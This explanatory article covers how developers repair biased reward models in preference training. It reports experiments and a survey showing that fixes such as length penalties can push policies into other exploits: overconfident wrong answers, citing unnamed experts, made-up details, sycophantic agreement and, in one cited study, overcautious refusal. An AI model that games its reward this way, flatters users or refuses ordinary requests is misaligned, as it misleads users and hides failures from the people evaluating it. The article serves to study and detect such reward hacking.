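Removing the length direction works both on reward models that favour length and on those that penalise it. On RewardBench 2, it lowered the old DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised verbose solutions, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Removing the length direction alone lowered average accuracy on the benchmark by 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together lowered it by the same amount.

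The method fails when the direction that encodes the bias also encodes something useful. All five reward models sometimes scored a wrong answer higher because the user had suggested it, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or had some other drawback. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards vary with how closely an answer resembles a particular model's writing, and they expect that removing a single direction is too simple to fix this.

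### Changing the training objective

Developers can instead leave the reward model as it is and subtract a charge for length during training:

reward − lambda × tokens / 100

Park and colleagues added a similar penalty to DPO. At one setting, their policy's win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. They called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Either way, Park and colleagues did only one training run at each setting.

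A stronger KL penalty limits every improvement as well as every exploit. Under the optimum formula, doubling beta from 0.1 to 0.2 in the earlier example cuts the useless sentence's share of answers from 75% to 29%. But suppose a useful feature also starts at 5% of answers, and raters choose it in 70% of otherwise equal pairs. The same change in beta limits that feature to 78% of answers, instead of nearly all of them.

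Early stopping has a similar weakness. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change which habits raise the reward. In the earlier illustrations, adding the useless sentence took less than a tenth of the KL distance at which true reward peaked, so a policy stopped at the peak could still have learned to add it. The team also needs fresh human judgements to find the peak.

### A length penalty that made the answers worse

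Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a repair suppresses one bias and the model learns to exploit another instead. To test whether this happens in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Beta was 0.02 and each run lasted 600 steps.

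They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three length-penalty settings (lambda = 0, 4 and 8). They then asked every policy 1,000 free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers matched the answer key.

| | Before training | Lambda 0 | Lambda 4 | Lambda 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
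| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. At 0.5, stated confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

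The penalty worked as intended, and a team that checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. But the policy got 15 more trivia questions in 100 wrong and became slightly more confident in its answers. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The share of right answers that the policy abandoned when the user asked "Are you sure?" did not change significantly.

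Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging. At lambda 8, an eight-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.64, and this reward model already scores hedged answers lower. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward for stated confidence drove the change. A percentage given on request also differs from a hedge in ordinary prose.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and falling accuracy accounts for 15 of them. The policy became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed about the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a length penalty can damage a property nobody was monitoring, but weaker evidence that training shifted the policy from one bias to another.

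It is also unclear how far the result generalises, because it comes from one small policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one judge. The 95% interval for accuracy at lambda 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Nobody measured whether the penalised policies refused more questions, although Lamparth and colleagues think refusals are unlikely to explain the drop.

Two outside results make substitution more believable. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty of the same form to three larger models with a different reward model. Quality still fell late in training, and the remaining exploit was overcautious refusal, though they showed this with examples and did not count refusals. An independent test of Skywork-Llama-8B found ten features that the model rewarded but a strong LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official,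 and made-up supporting details. So this reward model had other exploits available once padding was penalized.

### Why a fixed test set can't show that a repair worked

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by two questions: whether true reward rose after the repair, and whether another bias changed.

| | No other bias changed | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rose | Successful repair | Success with a side effect |
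| True reward stayed the same | No effect | Substitution |
| True reward fell | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The standard is slightly odd because a change in either direction counts, so a length repair that also reduced flattery would not qualify as a clean success.

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can separate a successful repair from a side effect, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds however many features the test set covers, and even if someone supplies the true reward for every answer in it. A small example shows why. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of answer:

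- padded and careful, with a true value of 1 and a reward of 2
- short and careful, with a true value of 2 and a reward of 1
- short and bluffing, with a true value of 0 and a reward of 1.5

A repair lowers the reward for the padded answer to 1. Beta is 0.5. Two teams apply the same repair to the same reward model, but start from different reference policies. Team A's writes the three kinds in proportions of 60%, 39% and 1%, and Team B's in proportions of 60%, 20% and 20%. The optimum formula gives these results after training:

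| | Team A, old reward | Team A, repaired | Team B, old reward | Team B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and careful | 91% | 59% | 86% | 45% |
| Short and careful | 8% | 38% | 4% | 15% |
| Short and bluffing | 1% | 3% | 11% | 40% |
| Average true value | 1.07 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Team A's policy improves, while Team B's replaces padding with confident hallucination and gets worse. A fixed test set containing all three kinds of answer would give both teams identical results, because they use the same reward model. The policies differ in the answers they write, which the test set doesn't contain.

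A second proof shows that a repair that halves every difference in score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling beta. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a repair.

Test sets can still help a team discard bad reward models, but they can't confirm that a repair worked. In one cited experiment with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

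Outputs from the policies themselves, however, are enough to identify the outcome of a repair. An auditor can train one policy on the old reward and one on the repaired reward, then measure each policy's outputs for true reward and for every spurious feature other than the one the repair targeted. The proof is short because the outcome categories are defined by those same quantities. The method is difficult in practice because nobody can measure true reward exactly or list every spurious feature.

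The paper uses "audit distribution" to mean the fixed test set. Its warning about audit scores therefore does not apply to a sample audit, in which people read the policy's own outputs, and its theorem supports doing such audits.

### Thirty repairs and no complete check

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough to establish a successful repair.

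| What the evidence shows | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but other biases went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the repair's effect on true reward in the policy's outputs | 13 |

Two of the five failures come from the team's own retests. In one, the direction removal of Fein and colleagues improved the length-controlled win rate for four reward models but lowered it for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The retest paper shares authors with the paper that proposed direction removal, so the team was reporting a failure of its own method. The 12 methods include ODIN and those of Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. A few works tracked length or refusals in the policy's answers, but none measured confidence.

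These counts show only that evidence is missing, and many of the 25 other repairs may work well. The standard they missed is also the survey's own. Still, the missing measurement would have exposed the problem in the GRPO experiment.

### Reading new outputs after each repair

The practical test is to train two policies from the same reference policy for the same number of steps, one on the old reward and one on the repaired reward. Comparing the repaired policy with an earlier checkpoint would mix the effect of the repair with the effect of more training. If the team has enough compute, it should repeat the test from a second reference policy, because the same repair can help one and harm another. Best-of-n selection is a quicker first check because it needs no training.

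Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Each needs its own kind of prompt.

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Length | Count words on ordinary prompts, and read for missing steps as well as padding |
| Confidence | Ask for a probability with each answer, and count hedges in ordinary answers |
| Sycophancy | Question the policy's right answers and count how many it abandons |
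| Accuracy | Use free-form questions with known answers |

The team needs to measure accuracy with free-form questions because multiple-choice questions did not reveal the damage in the GRPO experiment. By the formula for comparing two checkpoints, about 170 questions per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 41%. Detecting the smaller fall at lambda 4, from 56% to 52%, with the same probability would take about 2,400 per policy. More questions only make the measurement of each trained policy more precise. Two runs of the same recipe can still differ, so the team needs to train with several seeds before attributing a change to the repair.

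If true reward falls, the team can try the repair at, say, a quarter, a half and three quarters of its full strength. If true reward improves at a lower strength, the full repair was too strong. If no strength helps, the repair is probably removing something useful, for example by treating a necessary explanation as padding.

No list of measures covers every exploit, so some of the reading has to be open-ended. Suppose Ines and Tom's team wants to stop its policy from writing "I've double-checked this for accuracy." The team adds a few hundred pairs of answers that differ only in that line, labels them as ties, and retrains the reward model. It then trains two policies and gives Ines and Tom 100 unlabelled answers from each.

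| | Old reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stock sentence from the team's list | 43 | 7 |
| Answers with padding | 20 | 18 |
| Mean length in words | 212 | 209 |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 81% |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 30% | 31% |
| Accuracy on 400 free-form questions | 61% | 60% |
| Answers that cite unnamed experts | 4 | 22 |

Every measure chosen in advance suggests success. The last row was added only because Tom wrote "Which experts?" beside an answer about descaling a kettle, and then kept finding the phrase "Experts agree that" in other answers. Deleting the phrase from those answers lowers their reward by 0.3 on average, so the reward model still rewards signs that a claim has been checked, and the policy now produces those signs in another way.

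If the team only adds the new phrase to the list and repeats the repair, a third phrase will probably appear. It would be better to write pairs that cover the whole family: claims of checking, unnamed experts, unspecified studies and official guidance that the answer doesn't identify. The team should leave some of these out of the training pairs and use them to test whether the repair also works on wording that wasn't in training. Then it should train again and read a fresh sample.
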